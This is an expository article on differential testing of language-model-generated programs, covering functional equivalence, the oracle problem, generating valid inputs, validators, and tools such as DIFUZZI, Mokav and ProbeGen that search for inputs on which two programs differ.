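# Differential testing of generated programs: comparing executions on shared inputs to measure functional equivalence

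## What differential testing compares, and why equivalence can only be tested

Differential testing checks software by running two or more programs on the same inputs and comparing what they do. It doesn't need a list of correct answers. Engineers first used it on a large scale to find bugs in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Researchers now also use it on programs written by language models, to find out whether these programs behave like one another or like an existing one.

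A small case shows the method at work. The task is to count how often a string occurs in a text, ignoring the difference between capital and small letters. Here are two Python functions for it:

```python
def count_whole(text, s):
    return text.lower().count(s.lower())

def count_each(text, s):
    low = lambda t: "".join(c.lower() for c in t)
    return low(text).count(low(s))
```

`count_whole` lowercases the text all at once, while `count_each` lowercases it one character at a time. For the text "Banana" and the string "AN", both return 2. They agree on every text and string that contain no capital sigma, the Greek letter Σ. Greek has two lowercase sigmas, σ inside a word and ς at its end, and Unicode's case rules choose between them by position. For the text "ΣΣ" and the string "Σ", `count_whole` searches for "σ" in "σς" and returns 1, while `count_each` searches for it in "σσ" and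 returns 2. The pair is a simplified version of one that Allamanis and Yin (2025) found while comparing solutions to a programming benchmark for *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*.

Running both functions shows that they differ and yields an input on which anyone can reproduce the difference. It does not show which function is right or whether the difference matters. Here 2 is plainly the better count, but one has to go back to the task to see that. Allamanis and Yin remark that the difference might be irrelevant in a student exercise and significant in software for users in many countries.

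The programs compared can be single functions, as here, or complete command-line tools. A function takes arguments and returns a value. A command-line tool's input includes text from standard input, command-line options, the files it reads and the machine's settings. It writes results to standard output, and warnings and error messages to standard error. It also returns an exit code when it stops, a small whole number that is zero by convention if the run succeeded. The outcome record is whatever the tester keeps of all this from one run. If an existing program sets the standard, it is called the reference program. The generated programs being compared are called candidate programs. The shared input set contains the inputs on which all of these programs run. Testers seldom write these inputs by hand. They often use fuzzing, which means running programs on large numbers of inputs that a machine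 has generated or has made by altering earlier inputs.

### The missing oracle

An ordinary test pairs an input with an expected output, which somebody has to supply. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour in the system under test. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. A complete formal specification would serve, but most testers in industry don't have one and must check results by hand. Automation makes the problem worse, since a fuzzer can produce a million inputs, too many for anyone to work out the expected outputs. Some programs are written to find an answer nobody knows, so nobody can supply the expected output.

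In the early 1980s, Davis and Weyuker proposed a way around this called a pseudo-oracle, which is a second version of the program written independently by another team or in another language. The tester runs both versions on the same input and accepts the result if they agree. Versions that share a mistake agree on the wrong answer, so the method depends on how independent they are. Two correct programs can also disagree if the task allows several right answers. For example, if the task is to list the positions of certain items in any order, [3, 4] and [4, 3] are both right.

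In differential testing, the tester only has to write the inputs. Allamanis and Yin illustrate this by comparing a unit test, a short check of one piece of code, with what they call a probe. Both run the code in the same way, but the unit test asserts what value the code should return, while the probe just returns the value for comparison.

The term "differential testing" goes back to McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), which describes work at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. The group there generated random C programs, gave each one to several C compilers and looked for a compiler whose result differed from the others. Very few tests produced a difference, so engineers had to examine only those few. One compiler crashed on the constant 1E1000, and another rejected the legal expression 1==1==1. The group also generated random compiler options, and the first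 such test exposed a compiler that could not compile its own header files. The group found new bugs every day. Most were in the rival compilers used for comparison, though a significant number were in the company's own.

For years, differential testing was still used mainly on compilers. Csmith, a later generator of random C programs, led to a few hundred bug reports for GCC and LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. In *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, Le, Afshari and Su (2014) gave a single compiler many variants of one program, rather than giving one program to many compilers. All the variants had to behave alike on a chosen input. This method found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM in eleven months.

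McKeeman also saw that differential testing could help companies replace old compilers, as well as find bugs. Customers expect a new compiler to do what the old one did, and differential testing can flag every result that differs, whether or not the old result was correct.

### Full equivalence and equivalence on the inputs tried

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they show the same observable behaviour on every valid input, that is, on every input the task's specification allows. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, write the condition, in essence, as

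P ≡ Q if and only if P(x) = Q(x) for every x in V,

where V is the set of valid inputs. The restriction to valid inputs matters. Suppose two functions test whether a number is prime, and given −7 one raises an error while the other returns "false". If the task concerns positive whole numbers only, they can still be equivalent.

A tester can observe only equivalence on the input set, which means the same behaviour on every input tried. This is weaker than full equivalence because the programs may still differ on other inputs. Orion, a tool built by Le and colleagues, depends on this difference. It records which lines of a C program run on the chosen inputs, then deletes some of the lines that did not run, which cannot change the output on those inputs. In a program from GCC's test suite, one function checked ten values and aborted if any of them was wrong. All ten were right, so Orion could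 remove five of the abort commands with no visible effect. Called with other values, the altered function would let through errors that the original stopped. Similarly, a rewrite that silently drops the handling of a rare case can match its original on every input tried if none of them triggers that case.

Proof cannot always settle whether two programs are equivalent, because no procedure can decide this for every pair. The University of Washington's *Lecture 13*, from a course on the theory of computation, gives a short argument in terms of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a program. The argument also applies to ordinary code. Let Zero be a program that prints 0 whatever its input. Take any program M and any input w, and build a program Q that ignores its own input, runs M on w without showing the output, and prints 0 once M has finished. Q is equivalent to Zero exactly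 when M finishes on w. A procedure that decided equivalence would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no procedure can do that. Now replace Zero with Loop, a program that runs forever on every input. Q is equivalent to Loop exactly when M never finishes on w. Together, the two constructions show that no method can confirm every true equivalence and that none can confirm every true difference.

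The result concerns all pairs of programs at once, and a proof for a particular pair may well be possible. If both programs always stop and have finitely many valid inputs, one could in principle try every input, but this is rarely practical. Two functions that each take a pair of 32-bit integers have 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion runs a second would take nearly 600 years. Ravuri and Amarasinghe note that the problem is coNP-hard even without endless loops, which means that nobody knows a general method whose running time stays manageable as programs grow. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) concluded that any analysis that looks for an input on which two programs differ must be unsound or incomplete. Differential testing is incomplete because it misses some differences, though the ones it reports did occur.

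Equivalence is a claim about every valid input, so one valid input on which two programs produce different outcomes refutes it, however many others match. Matches cannot prove equivalence while any valid inputs remain untried. For example, a million English texts would not reveal the difference between `count_whole` and `count_each`. Those matches would still be some evidence of equivalence, with a strength that depends on how the tester chose the inputs and how large a share of them a difference would affect.

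A difference in output disproves equivalence only under certain conditions. The programs must be deterministic, since a program that prints the time of day gives different outputs on different runs. Both must also finish, because a program that is still running when the tester stops waiting might later have produced a matching output. Finally, the input must be valid and the difference relevant, which can be a matter of judgement. Allamanis and Yin used a language model to discard counterexamples that only exploited gaps in the task description. After this filtering, 24% of the generated programs that had passed a benchmark's unit tests still differed from the benchmark's own solution. Adjusting for errors in the filtering reduced the figure to 18.7%.

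### Four choices behind every verdict

A verdict from differential testing is always relative to four choices: which inputs to run, which parts of the behaviour to observe, how to compare the observations, and what to do when a run fails. For a shared input set X the definition is:

P and Q are equivalent on X if N(o(P, x)) = N(o(Q, x)) for every x in X.

The outcome record o(P, x) comes from running P on x. The normalisation N rewrites this record into a standard form that removes irrelevant differences, such as the order of a list when any order is allowed. The failure rule determines what o records for crashes, time-outs and other runs that did not end normally, and how N rewrites those records.

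Whether the two counting functions are equivalent depends on each choice. They are equivalent when X contains only English texts, but not when it includes "ΣΣ". If o included the running time, they would differ on nearly every input. If N reduced each count to "found" or "not found", the results 1 and 2 would match. Given the number 5 instead of a text, both functions fail, but `count_whole` raises an `AttributeError` and `count_each` raises a `TypeError`. This counts as a difference if the failure rule compares error types, but not if it treats all errors alike.

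*DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) presents a fuzzing tool that compares two Python or Java programs and reports a similarity score, the fraction of tested inputs on which they agree.

| Work | Inputs | Observables | Comparison | Failure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKeeman | Generated C programs and compiler options | How each run ended; output of the compiled program | Same output, with decimals printed to a few digits | Keep tests that crash the compiler under test; discard those that crash only a comparison compiler |
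| Allamanis and Yin | Arguments from a language model that has read both programs | Return value | Equal values; nearly equal decimals also match | All errors count as the same |
| Dristi and Dwyer, DIFUZZI | Fuzzed inputs, by default up to 1,000 | Return value or standard output | Identical output | Two failures count as agreement |

Decimals that count as equal when they are close enough do not quite fit the formula. The first of three values can be close enough to the second, and the second to the third, while the first and third are too far apart. Rewriting each output separately and then checking for equality cannot reproduce this, so a tool with such a tolerance has to compare outputs in pairs.

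### Three uses with language models

Researchers put the method to three main uses on generated programs, and a mismatch means something different in each.

A language model given the same request many times will write many different programs. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat these as several implementations of one specification, like McKeeman's compilers. They fuzz one candidate to collect inputs, run all the candidates on them and group the candidates by behaviour. Ravuri and Amarasinghe do much the same with inputs written by a language model, and put two candidates in the same behaviour cluster only if their outputs match on every input. There is no reference program, so a mismatch shows only that at least one candidate is wrong, provided the task has a single correct output for each input. Ravuri and Amarasinghe state this assumption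 and exclude other tasks. Both groups then return a program from the largest cluster. This is a form of voting that is only as reliable as the candidates are independent, and they may all come from one model.

When a model rewrites existing code, the original is the reference. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to speed up or simplify Python programs without changing what they did. They ran each rewrite and its original on 1,000 or 2,000 fuzzed inputs and counted a single mismatch as a change of behaviour. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites failed. These figures depend heavily on what counts as a failure. They excluded 830 of the 4,368 rewrites because of time-outs or compilation errors. Of the rest, 26% failed; counting the 830 as failures too would have raised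 the share to 40%.

The most demanding use is to score a model's reconstruction of a whole program. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives a working program and its documentation, but no source code, to a coding agent, which is a language model that can run commands and edit files. The agent must write a replacement, in any programming language. Hidden tests then check whether the replacement behaves like the original, for example in its standard output, its exit codes and the files it writes. The original's behaviour is correct by definition, mistakes included, as with McKeeman's retiring compilers. The agent may run the original as often as it wants, so it can see the correct behaviour for any input it thinks to try. The tests, a median of 770 per program, cover only part of what the original does, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Some check only that certain strings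 appear in the output, so a replacement can pass them even if the rest of its output differs.

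## Generating inputs that the programs should accept

Equivalence covers valid inputs only, so a tester has to produce inputs that the task allows. Random data seldom qualifies. Suppose the task is to find a number in a sorted list of distinct integers and return its position, or −1 if the list does not contain it. Here are two functions for it:

```python
def search_halving(xs, t):
    lo, hi = 0, len(xs) - 1
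    while lo <= hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if xs[mid] == t:
            return mid
        if xs[mid] < t:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid - 1
    return -1

def search_scan(xs, t):
    return xs.index(t) if t in xs else -1
```

`search_halving` is a binary search, and `search_scan` checks each element in order from the start. They agree on every sorted list of distinct integers. On the unsorted list [7, 2, 5] with target 7, `search_scan` returns 0, but `search_halving` returns −1 because it compares 7 with the middle element, 2, and drops everything to the left of 2. The task does not say what should happen with an unsorted list, so neither function is wrong.

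A tester who ignored the sorting rule would get many false alarms of this kind. Three different numbers have six possible orders, so searching for each number in every order makes 18 searches. The two functions disagree on 6 of them, so two equivalent programs would get a similarity score of two-thirds. Valid inputs are much rarer among longer lists. Ten different numbers have about 3.6 million possible orders, and only one of those is sorted.

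Invalid inputs can also produce false agreement. Many programs read text in a fixed format and stop with an error at the first line that does not fit. If a fuzzer feeds random bytes to two such programs, both fail immediately and most of their code never runs. If the comparison treats two failures as a match, each of these runs counts as evidence that the programs are equivalent.

Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, had trouble generating valid inputs with Atheris, a Python fuzzer that alters bytes without regard to what they mean. One of their tasks took a sorted array and its size, so an input was valid only if the array was in order and the size matched its length.

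### Where inputs come from

A benchmark's own tests are the easiest source of inputs. People usually wrote them with the task in mind, so most of the inputs are valid, but each problem has few tests. HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, the three collections of programming problems in Dristi and Dwyer's refactoring study, have on average 7.7, 3.0 and 21.2 tests per problem. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *HARDTESTGEN* that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong.

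Altering the inputs of existing tests produces more tests, but a small change often breaks a rule that the inputs must follow. Raising one number in a sorted list, for example, may leave it unsorted. In *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) decided against this approach for their tool TRAILS because they would have had to write alterations for many types of object and then check a large number of results.

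In property-based testing, a programmer describes what a valid input looks like and a library generates random examples that fit the description. The inputs are valid if the description is right, but somebody has to supply a description for every task. Dristi and Dwyer used a similar method in 2025, when GPT-4 drafted the constraints for 464 problems and they checked all of them by hand.

Random generation also favours typical inputs over extreme ones. He, Choi and colleagues give the example of summing the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A simple program walks each path separately, which is quick on a random tree because few nodes are far from the root. On a chain, where every node but the last has one child, the same program needs about five billion steps for 100,000 nodes and may run out of time. A random generator will almost never produce a chain of that size.

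A language model can write inputs directly from the task description. This works for simple formats, such as two integers, but less well when the parts of an input depend on one another. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a square matrix in which every row must increase, and reports that 40.1% of directly written inputs broke the rules of their task. The study used GPT-3.5, so the rate is probably lower with newer models. Tambon and Papadakis also point out that a model simply asked for inputs tends to write common cases, while the program may go wrong on unusual ones. TRAILS therefore has the model list the different behaviours the description calls for, then write inputs for each.

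The usual way to avoid invalid inputs is to have the model write a program that generates the inputs. This program does the sorting and counting, and it can produce thousands of inputs without further calls to the model. Liu and colleagues tested this on C++ programs by replacing inputs the model wrote directly with a generator, leaving the rest of their method unchanged. The share of failing tests that pointed to a real bug rose from about 59% to 76%.

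A generator can produce valid inputs that are nearly all alike. If the target in the search task is a random 32-bit integer, the chance that a list of 20 numbers contains it is about one in 200 million, so almost every test would compare −1 with −1. For problems whose answers fall into categories, such as "yes" and "no", He, Choi and colleagues have the model write a separate generator for each category. They also have it write typical wrong solutions, and generators for inputs that should make those solutions fail.

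Coverage-guided fuzzing uses feedback from the running program to choose inputs. The fuzzer adds code to the program to record which parts run. It starts from a few inputs, alters them, and keeps any altered input that reaches new code to alter further. This lets it get past nested conditions one at a time, although a random input would rarely satisfy them all at once. *TestMap* (2026) describes two older Java tools that use feedback in related ways. Randoop builds sequences of method calls, runs them, and discards the illegal or redundant ones. EvoSuite uses a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies whole sets of tests and keeps the best, for example those with the highest coverage.

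Coverage does not help a fuzzer find differences that do not depend on reaching new code. The two counting functions from the opening example contain no if-statements, so a single English text runs every line of both. After that, coverage would not guide the fuzzer towards a capital sigma.

A high rate of valid inputs also doesn't guarantee that a test set will reveal many differences between programs. *DiffSpec* (2024) reports tests on implementations of eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside an operating system's kernel. Three baseline methods, based on fuzzing or on language models, found 4, 27 and 75 inputs on which the implementations behaved differently. The DiffSpec tool found 1,901, although a smaller share of its inputs were valid (69%). It had given its language model information about categories of bugs and about differences between the implementations' code. The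 count overstates the number of separate problems, since many inputs can expose the same bug.

### How DIFUZZI builds and checks a generator

DIFUZZI, the fuzzing tool from October 2026, combines a model-written generator with coverage-guided fuzzing. Dristi and Dwyer built it to replace the manual work in their earlier studies. The user supplies a reference program, one or more candidates, at least one example input and, optionally, a description of the task.

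First, a language model reads the reference, the examples and any description, and writes a generator. A fuzzer produces only strings of bytes, so the generator has to turn any such string into an input for the reference. Dristi and Dwyer illustrate this step with binary search. A simplified generator along the same lines looks like this:

```python
def generate(data):
    n = data.ConsumeIntInRange(0, 20)
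    xs = sorted({data.ConsumeIntInRange(-100, 100) for _ in range(n)})
    if xs and data.ConsumeBool():
        t = xs[data.ConsumeIntInRange(0, len(xs) - 1)]
    else:
        t = data.ConsumeIntInRange(-100, 100)
    return xs, t
```

Here `data` supplies numbers made from the fuzzer's bytes. The curly brackets build a set, which removes duplicates, and `sorted` puts the numbers in order, so every list obeys the rule. The target sometimes comes from the list and sometimes does not, so the tests include successful and unsuccessful searches. Changing a byte may change the list or the target, but the input stays valid.

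DIFUZZI then puts the generator through three checks:

1. The generator must compile and provide the function that DIFUZZI calls.
2. It must turn each of 100 random byte strings into an input without an error or a time-out.
3. The reference must return or exit normally on each of those inputs within a time limit.

If a check fails, DIFUZZI sends the error messages and the failing examples back to the model for repair. If no version passes within three attempts, it stops and gives no score for that reference or any of its candidates.

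Fuzzing begins once a generator has passed, and the coverage of both programs guides the choice of inputs. DIFUZZI excludes the generator's code from the coverage measurement, because the fuzzer would otherwise spend time reaching new parts of the generator. It discards duplicate inputs and, by default, stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds, whichever comes first.

Dristi and Dwyer tried DIFUZZI on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs from coding benchmarks. On average, the inputs covered 96% of the branches in the Python references and 99% of those in the Java references. The references failed on only 8 of about 459,000 inputs.

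The coverage figures are good evidence that the generators did not leave large parts of the references unused. However, they are averages over the references, so they would not reveal an unused branch in a candidate. Users can check for one in DIFUZZI's report on the pair, which gives coverage for both programs. Even full coverage does not guarantee that the tests include every kind of input the task allows. For example, lists of distinct integers can exercise every branch of a binary search, so full coverage would not reveal a lack of repeated numbers in the tests, even if the task allowed them.

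The low number of failures (8) is weaker evidence that the inputs are valid. Few failures were likely after the third check, which had already sent back any generator whose trial inputs made the reference fail. An input can also break the rules of the task without making the reference fail.

### When "valid" means that the reference did not fail

Binary search is an example where an illegal input can pass the checks. Given an unsorted list of integers, `search_halving` does not crash but returns an answer that may be meaningless. If the model's generator did not sort the list, it would still pass all three checks, and its inputs would reach every branch of the reference without adding to the failure count. DIFUZZI would then report differences between `search_halving` and `search_scan`, although the two are equivalent on every input the task allows.

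The rule can also exclude legal inputs. If the task allows empty lists but the reference crashes on them, a generator that sometimes produces one will fail the third check. The model receives the crash as an error to fix, and the obvious fix is to stop producing empty lists. The comparison then can't reveal the bug in the reference or show whether a candidate handles empty lists correctly. Legal inputs on which the reference is too slow can disappear in the same way. Losing these inputs matters little if the tester only wants to know whether a rewrite preserves what worked in the original, but it matters more if the aim is to find out which program is correct.

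Tambon and Papadakis use a similar rule in TRAILS, which evaluates a single generated program without a reference. If the program crashes on an input without handling the error, TRAILS treats the input as invalid. They accept that this may discard valid and relevant inputs, because it is hard to tell whether the program or the input is at fault. The risk is greater than in DIFUZZI because the program under test also determines which inputs are valid. As a partial safeguard, TRAILS labels the program faulty if several of the listed behaviours in a row yield no valid input.

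A separate validator removes this dependence on how a program happens to behave. It is a function that checks an input against the written task. For the search task, one line is enough to check the order:

```python
all(a < b for a, b in zip(xs, xs[1:]))
```

This line rejects [7, 2, 5] and accepts the empty list, regardless of what any program does with them. He, Choi and colleagues have a model write such a function from the problem statement, covering types, ranges and relations between values, and they discard every input that fails it. *rStar-Coder* (2025) likewise uses one model-written function to generate inputs and another to validate them. In *CodeContests+* (2025), one model-based agent writes the generator and a second writes the validator. When inputs fail, the first agent gets them back with the validator's comments and can revise the generator. In all these arrangements, models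 write both functions from the same description, so a misreading in one may recur in the other.

Validators therefore need checking too. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) describes a test that runs each model-written validator on inputs already known to be legal and discards the validator if it rejects any of them. This process produced 289 validators within five rounds, 280 of them in the first. A validator that accepted everything would also pass, since all the known inputs are legal. A second filter helps by running all the known correct solutions on each new input and keeping the input only if 95% of the solutions agree. An unsorted list would probably fail this filter if some solutions used binary search and others scanned the list. But the filter requires known correct solutions, and applying it to the candidates under comparison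 instead would remove the inputs that show how they differ.

### Drawing inputs from both programs

A fuzzer that measures coverage in only one of the two programs can miss a special case in the other. Both of these functions decide whether a year is a leap year:

```python
def leap_short(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)

def leap_long(y):
    if y < 1582:
        return y % 4 == 0
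    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
```

`leap_long` has a special case for years before the calendar reform of 1582, when every fourth year was a leap year. The years 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024 exercise every condition in `leap_short`, and the two functions agree on all four. Coverage of `leap_short` therefore can't guide a fuzzer to earlier years, but coverage of `leap_long` can, because it shows that one branch has not run yet. The fuzzer may still need many attempts to find a difference, because the functions differ on only 12 of the years from 1 to 1581, such as 1500. A year like 1501 reaches the new branch, but both functions return the same result.

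If `leap_long` is the reference, the candidate has left out a special case, and inputs drawn from the candidate alone may not reveal the omission. If `leap_short` is the reference, the candidate has added behaviour that inputs drawn from the reference may never trigger. In *ScenEval*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024) distinguish omission errors, which are defects on the inputs that the reference is meant to handle, from commission errors, where the generated program does something beyond them. Their example of a commission error is malicious code.

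To look for both, Paul and colleagues ran EvoSuite on the reference program and on the Java program that ChatGPT had written for the same task. Each run produced a set of tests with expected outputs. They removed any test that failed on the program it came from, then ran both sets on both programs. They counted ChatGPT's program as correct only if both programs passed every remaining test.

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, use the same idea where neither program is a reference. They replace words in a task description with words of similar meaning and check whether the model still writes an equivalent program. They generate test inputs from each of the two programs and run both programs on the union of the two sets:

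P and P′ count as different if P(d) ≠ P′(d) for some d in TS(P) ∪ TS(P′).

P is the program written from the original description, P′ is the one written from the altered description, and TS(P) is the set of test inputs generated from P. On average, changing two or three words of the description was enough to make P′ behave differently from P. The model appears more robust than it is if TS(P) misses a real difference, and may appear less robust if TS(P) includes inputs that the task does not allow. TS(P) can include such inputs because the tests are generated from the code, not the task description. Removing the tests that fail on P still leaves any illegal inputs that P runs on without failing.

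Drawing inputs from every program takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates. He et al. draw inputs from only one candidate, which they pick at random when they sample a model repeatedly with the same request. These inputs may never trigger a special case that exists only in another candidate, and that candidate will then be placed in the same behaviour cluster as programs that lack the special case.

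DIFUZZI tracks the coverage of both programs but uses only the reference to define the range of possible inputs. The model writes the generator without seeing any candidate, and DIFUZZI reuses it for every candidate of the same reference. If the reference is `leap_short` and the example input is 2024, the model might write a generator for years from 1600 to 2400. The fuzzer could then never reach the special case in `leap_long`.

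## Searching for an input on which two programs differ

A tester can use valid inputs to estimate how often two programs agree, or to look for a single input on which they differ. These two aims call for different inputs. Suppose the task is to return the first position of the highest score in a non-empty list:

```python
def top_first(scores):
    best = 0
    for i in range(1, len(scores)):
        if scores[i] > scores[best]:
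            best = i
    return best

def top_last(scores):
    best = 0
    for i in range(1, len(scores)):
        if scores[i] >= scores[best]:
            best = i
    return best
```

`top_last` differs from `top_first` only in using `>=` instead of `>`. Their outputs differ only when several scores tie for highest, in which case `top_first` returns the position of the earliest and `top_last` returns the position of the latest.

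To estimate how often two programs agree, the tester draws inputs at random from a fixed distribution. If the inputs are lists of three scores, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, about 0.15% of the lists have a tie for the highest score. The functions agree on the other 99.85%, and a large sample will give a figure close to that. The source of the inputs can bias the estimate. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) warns that a model's code may look better on inputs generated by the same model than on inputs from another model. Its experiments therefore start the fuzzer from the benchmark's test inputs.

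Random sampling is a poor way to find a rare difference. If two programs differ on a fraction p of the inputs, the chance that n random inputs all miss the difference is (1 − p)^n. For the two functions, 100 random lists miss it 86% of the time and 1,000 lists miss it 22% of the time. If scores can go up to a million, 1,000 lists miss it 99.85% of the time. Yet anyone who compares the two functions line by line will soon think to try a tie.

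Random inputs are a good start, because many faulty programs fail on almost any input. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) compared random inputs with inputs chosen by a coding agent. On one collection of faulty programs, a single random input scored 0.65 on a normalised measure of how many faults a test set exposes, while a single input from the agent scored 0.32. Further random inputs added little to the score, and each further input from the agent added nearly six times as much.

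A language model can read two programs and suggest an input on which they might differ, but it often mispredicts what code will do. The only way to confirm a difference is to run both programs on that input. If the outputs match, the run can still show how close the input came to producing different outputs, which helps in choosing the next one.

### Mokav's loop

Etemadi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Mokav*, built a search of this kind for pairs of Python programs. It works as follows:

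1. The user supplies two programs, P and Q, and an example input on which their outputs match.
2. Mokav runs both programs on the example and records the output. It also looks for a variable that occurs in both programs but takes a value in one that it never takes in the other.
3. A language model receives the two programs, a short description of each, the example and the recorded data. It proposes ten new inputs.
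4. Mokav runs both programs on these inputs. If the outputs differ on any of them, it returns that input and stops. Otherwise it collects the same data for the first of the ten inputs, passes them to the model and asks for ten more. It gives up after ten rounds.

For the two scoring functions, the loop could go as follows, with one input per round to keep the example short. On the example [3, 8, 5], both functions return 1, and `best` takes the values 0 and 1 in both. Because of the `>=`, the model next tries a tie, [4, 4, 9]. Both functions return 2, but Mokav reports that `best` took the value 1 in `top_last` and never did in `top_first`. The tie changed `best` in `top_last`, but the higher score at the end then set it to 2 in both functions. The tie therefore has to be between the highest scores. On [4, 9, 9], `top_first` returns 1 and `top_last` returns 2.

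For some pairs of programs, the first input tried is enough to show a difference. *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents handle long contexts, includes one program that counts the values greater than or equal to a target and another that counts only the values greater than it. Their counts differ on any input that contains the target.

Etemadi and colleagues tested Mokav on 1,535 pairs of programs from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Each pair was a contestant's last wrong answer to a problem and their first accepted one, so the two programs were sure to differ on some input. Using GPT-3.5, Mokav found an input on which the programs differed for 81.7% of the pairs. Pynguin, a tool that evolves Python tests for high coverage, found one for 4.9%, and Differential Prompting, a method from 2023, found one for 37.3%.

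These comparisons don't isolate the effect of feedback. Differential Prompting normally starts from one faulty program, has a model write corrected versions, and compares them with the original. Etemadi and colleagues used only its last step, adapted so that the model sees one of the two programs and no example input, and writes 100 inputs at once. Pynguin also generated its tests from one program. Mokav was already ahead of both after its first round, when it scored 58.9% with ten inputs per pair.

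Removing the example input from Mokav, along with the execution data that depend on it, cut the success rate to 26.3%, mainly because the model no longer had information about what type of input the programs took. Removing only the outputs and variable values cut the rate to 79.4%, a small loss given that five repeats of the full method ranged from 80.1% to 81.7%. The extra rounds clearly helped, but most of the gain seems to have come from trying again rather than from detailed information about why an attempt had failed.

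With GPT-4o, released in May 2024, the success rate rose to 85.5%. Every version of Mokav failed to find a differing input for the same 178 pairs, most of which required exact arithmetic. In one of these pairs, the programs differ only in that one computes `int(n / k)` and the other `n // k`. The first rounds the quotient to a floating-point number, so for positive numbers the results can differ only when n has at least 16 digits. For n = 9007199254740993 and k = 1, the first result is too low by 1. The programs then check whether the result is odd, so they take different branches.

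### Harder pairs and newer models

The official Codeforces tests had already caught the faults in Mokav's pairs. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) looked for faults that were harder to detect. They collected 324 wrong Codeforces submissions, giving priority to those that had passed all the original tests before another contestant found an input that broke them, and removed any that a random generator could break within a minute. The best models of early 2025 found a failing input for fewer than 9% of the rest. OpenAI's o3-mini reached only 9.3% when it was also shown a correct solution, which gave it a pair of programs to compare, as in Mokav.

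Newer models do far better on a similar kind of problem. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,046 faulty programs that had passed another site's standard tests until a user found a failing input. Claude Opus 4.8 found failing inputs for 67% of them and the best model for 77%, both in a single answer without running any code. These programs differ from those of Sinha and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of programs alone.

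Deng and colleagues also provide some of the clearest evidence that running code helps. They gave two smaller models a sandbox, an isolated environment for running their own tests. Across all the faulty programs in the study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate rose from 16% to 41%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 31% to 58%. Training the Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with most of the reward given for inputs that broke a program, raised its success rate to 63%.

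Xie and colleagues had models write test sets for recent Codeforces problems without seeing the programs under test. With 50 inputs per problem, an agent that could run code exposed 90.3% of the faulty programs, while the same model answering in one call exposed 66.5%. Mixing inputs from four separate calls, still 50 in total, closed about half of the gap, so part of the agent's advantage may come from extra attempts.

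In larger projects, the main difficulty can be reaching the relevant code. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) compares versions of four Python libraries before and after 463 pull requests (proposed code changes). The tool gives the model a list of the public functions that lead to the changed lines, then reports which changed lines no test has reached yet, for both the old and the new version. It found a difference in behaviour for 78.2% of the pull requests. On the larger of the two datasets, using GPT-5 mini, it found differences for 350 of 439 pull requests, while a version of an earlier tool, Testora, found them for 277 with the same model and more than four times as many tests. For a one-line change in the Keras library, all of Testora's tests failed because they tried to import a module that did not exist.

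Developers intended many of these differences, since they usually change code to change what it does. For 70 pull requests, only DiffTestGen found a difference, and a model judged seven of those differences unintended. Hu and colleagues confirmed five of the seven as bugs.

### ProbeGen and the advantage of not predicting the answer

Allamanis and Yin's tool, ProbeGen, also alternates between proposing inputs and running programs. Its probes are easier to write than unit tests because they do not state the expected values, so a model can choose a useful input even when it cannot work out the correct output.

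In one of their examples, a function must decide whether a character can get from the top left cell of a grid to the bottom right cell without falling into a hole. The character follows a list of directions, taking at least one step in each. The model wrote two inputs, expecting "true" for the first and "false" for the second. Both programs correctly returned "false" for the first and "true" for the second. They would have failed unit tests that used the model's expected outputs, even though they were right on both inputs. Comparing the programs' outputs with each other shows only that these inputs don't separate the programs.

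In the next round the model found an input on which the two programs differed, but its explanation was wrong. Its hypothesis was that one program stopped exploring a path too early. In fact the candidate allowed the character to take no steps in a given direction, so it found a path that the rules forbid. The model's reasoning only had to lead to a useful input, because running both programs on that input was enough to show the difference.

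The model took four rounds to find the capital sigma from the opening example. It first tried ordinary words, mixed capitals, an empty text and a search string that was too short. Both programs behaved the same each time, and the model then tried unusual characters.

ProbeGen can also follow several lines of attempts at once. Allamanis and Yin compared ways to divide a fixed number of model calls between separate attempts and further rounds of feedback. Further rounds generally helped more, though some variety at the start kept the search from getting stuck on one idea. They settled on three first attempts, each followed by two second attempts. Each of the six second attempts is then followed by two more rounds, for a total of at most 21 calls per pair of programs.

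They applied this search to about 10,000 programs that models had written for LBPP, a Python benchmark with a reference solution for every task. The search found differences in 24% of the programs that had passed the unit tests. The two researchers judged that 77% of the counterexamples they examined by hand showed a difference that mattered, which lowered the figure to 18.7% (rounded down to 18% in the paper's summary).

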